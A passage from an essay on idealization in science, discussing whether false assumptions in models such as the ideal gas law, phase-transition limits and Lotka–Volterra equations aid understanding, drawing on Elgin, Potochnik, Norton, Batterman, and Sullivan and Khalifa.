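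Rice and Robert Batterman justify such models by universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. Renormalization, a mathematical technique that coarse-grains a system repeatedly, can show which of the system's details don't affect its large-scale behaviour.

Boiling is a harder case for the view that falsehoods are separable. Physicists usually define a change from liquid to gas by an abrupt break in a mathematical curve. With a finite number of molecules, the curve can be extremely steep but is always smooth, so a true break requires infinitely many. No real liquid has infinitely many molecules, but without assuming that it does, the explanation no longer contains the break. In *Idealization and modeling*, Batterman (2009) similarly argues that explaining how dripping water breaks into drops requires treating the liquid as continuous, and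 that a completely detailed description could not provide a full understanding of the process.

Norton answers that the theory of phase transitions needs only approximations. Physicists calculate how a finite system's properties change as it grows, and use the limiting values to describe large but finite systems. They do not have to suppose that an infinite system exists, and it is safer not to, because infinite systems can behave strangely. Norton shows, for example, that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving with no cause, violating conservation of energy. His answer seems right about boiling, since no thermometer could distinguish a kettle's very steep curve from a true break.

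The lattice gas is also less false than it looks, because its collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, as collisions in a simple real fluid do. Philosophers still dispute whether universality could explain anything if the model and the real system had nothing in common.

### Do the false parts help anyone understand?

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that some inaccuracies improve understanding. She calls them felicitous falsehoods because they reveal features that an accurate description would obscure. One of her examples is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations in which predators multiply when prey are plentiful and decline when they have eaten too many. The equations apply to cheetahs and gazelles, starfish and molluscs, and predatory lenders and their borrowers. Accurate accounts of how each pair hunts, breeds or lends would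 all differ, so a reader could easily miss what the pairs have in common.

Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that people understand a phenomenon by grasping a causal pattern in it, and that the relevant pattern depends on what they want to know. Biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes genetic drift from the model. Drift is the random change in inherited traits caused by chance differences in who reproduces. The assumption is acceptable when the aim is to understand the role of natural selection, even if drift had some effect on the outcome, but it is useless for understanding drift itself.

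Unlike Strevens, Potochnik therefore allows scientists to idealize causes that do make a difference. Attraction between molecules changes the pressure of the carbon dioxide in the 1-litre container by several bar, but the ideal gas law can still explain why heating the container raises the pressure.

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that only a model's true parts have epistemic value, meaning value for knowledge or understanding, and that its false parts are merely convenient. They point out that physicists can derive a more accurate equation without assuming that molecules don't interact:

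PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here V is the volume per mole, B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for those among three, and so on. With the van der Waals constants for carbon dioxide at 300 K, B is about −0.10 litres per mole, so B/V is about −10 per cent when a mole occupies 1 litre and −0.4 per cent when it occupies 25. The accurate equation therefore shows that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that they are absent. That assumption would be misleading if the terms did not shrink as V grew.

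Sullivan and Khalifa also deny that a falsehood gains epistemic value just by making a truth easier to notice. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's intelligence is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished him. The story helps these people, but it has no scientific merit. In earlier work with Doyle, Egan and colleagues, Khalifa had assumed that easier calculation and greater salience did have epistemic value.

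Elgin replies that the longer equation can give too much information. Readers assume that every term is there for a reason, so terms that make no difference distract them from those that do. Rice would reject the division into true and false parts. His later paper *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided like this. That reply is reasonable for the lattice gas but weaker for the ideal gas, because van der Waals corrected two of its assumptions separately and anyone can calculate the effect of each.

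Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, offers a broader reply. Veritism is the view that explanations must be true, or at least approximately true. Potochnik argues that it leaves three features of science unexplained:

- Scientists keep idealized explanations after more accurate ones become available.
- They use several different accounts of the same phenomenon.
- Their explanations depend on what they find interesting as well as on what is true.

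The first point is compatible with Sullivan and Khalifa's view, because they accept that scientists may keep an idealization forever if it is convenient. The other two are also compatible with it, since people with different interests can look for different truths.

Potochnik also argues that extra accuracy can destroy the pattern an explanation is meant to show. But one can state the pattern for gases without any falsehood, since PV/nRT approaches 1 as any gas gets thinner. Potochnik accepts that science provides true knowledge of patterns like this. She denies that this makes veritism correct, because the explanation is of a real gas, and no real gas consists of points that don't interact.

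Both sides therefore accept that an idealized model must fit its subject reasonably well and that its simplicity helps people use it. They disagree about whether helping someone grasp a truth counts as epistemic value or as convenience. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a bounded agent that could never work through the longer equation. Sullivan and Khalifa grant that a model may have to be simple enough for scientists to follow before it can give them any understanding.

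### Would an inquirer without limits idealize?

An inquirer that could track every molecule and calculate anything instantly would not need McMullin's idealizations, which make hard problems manageable, or Wimsatt's, which help find errors it would not make. It could follow Strevens's advice by simply listing the causes that make no difference. If Norton is right, it would not need infinitely many molecules to explain boiling either. Potochnik attributes idealization to the world's complexity and the limits of our minds, which suggests that an unlimited mind could do without it.

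Elgin thinks this puts too much emphasis on human limits. She compares models to calculus, which greatly extends what people can work out and is something nobody regards as a crutch. She also discusses a dripping tap, where the neck of water just before a drop breaks off is so much longer than it is wide that modellers can treat it as a line and ignore gravity. Elgin argues that even a complete calculation for one tap would not show that gravity is irrelevant at that moment, or that other liquids break in the same shape.

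The comparison with calculus is weak, because calculus does not require false assumptions. An unlimited inquirer could also calculate the drops of every liquid, not just those from one tap, and see that their shapes match.

Elgin's point about gravity is harder to answer. To learn that gravity makes no difference to the drop's shape, an inquirer must work out what would happen without it, and every tap on Earth is subject to gravity. Strevens's test similarly requires a gas without collisions. Even an inquirer with no limits would therefore have reason to study imaginary drops and gases. But it could report the result as a plain truth, such as "without gravity, the drop would break in the same shape". It would never have to use the imaginary drop in place of the real one, as people often must when they cannot solve the full equations for a dripping tap.
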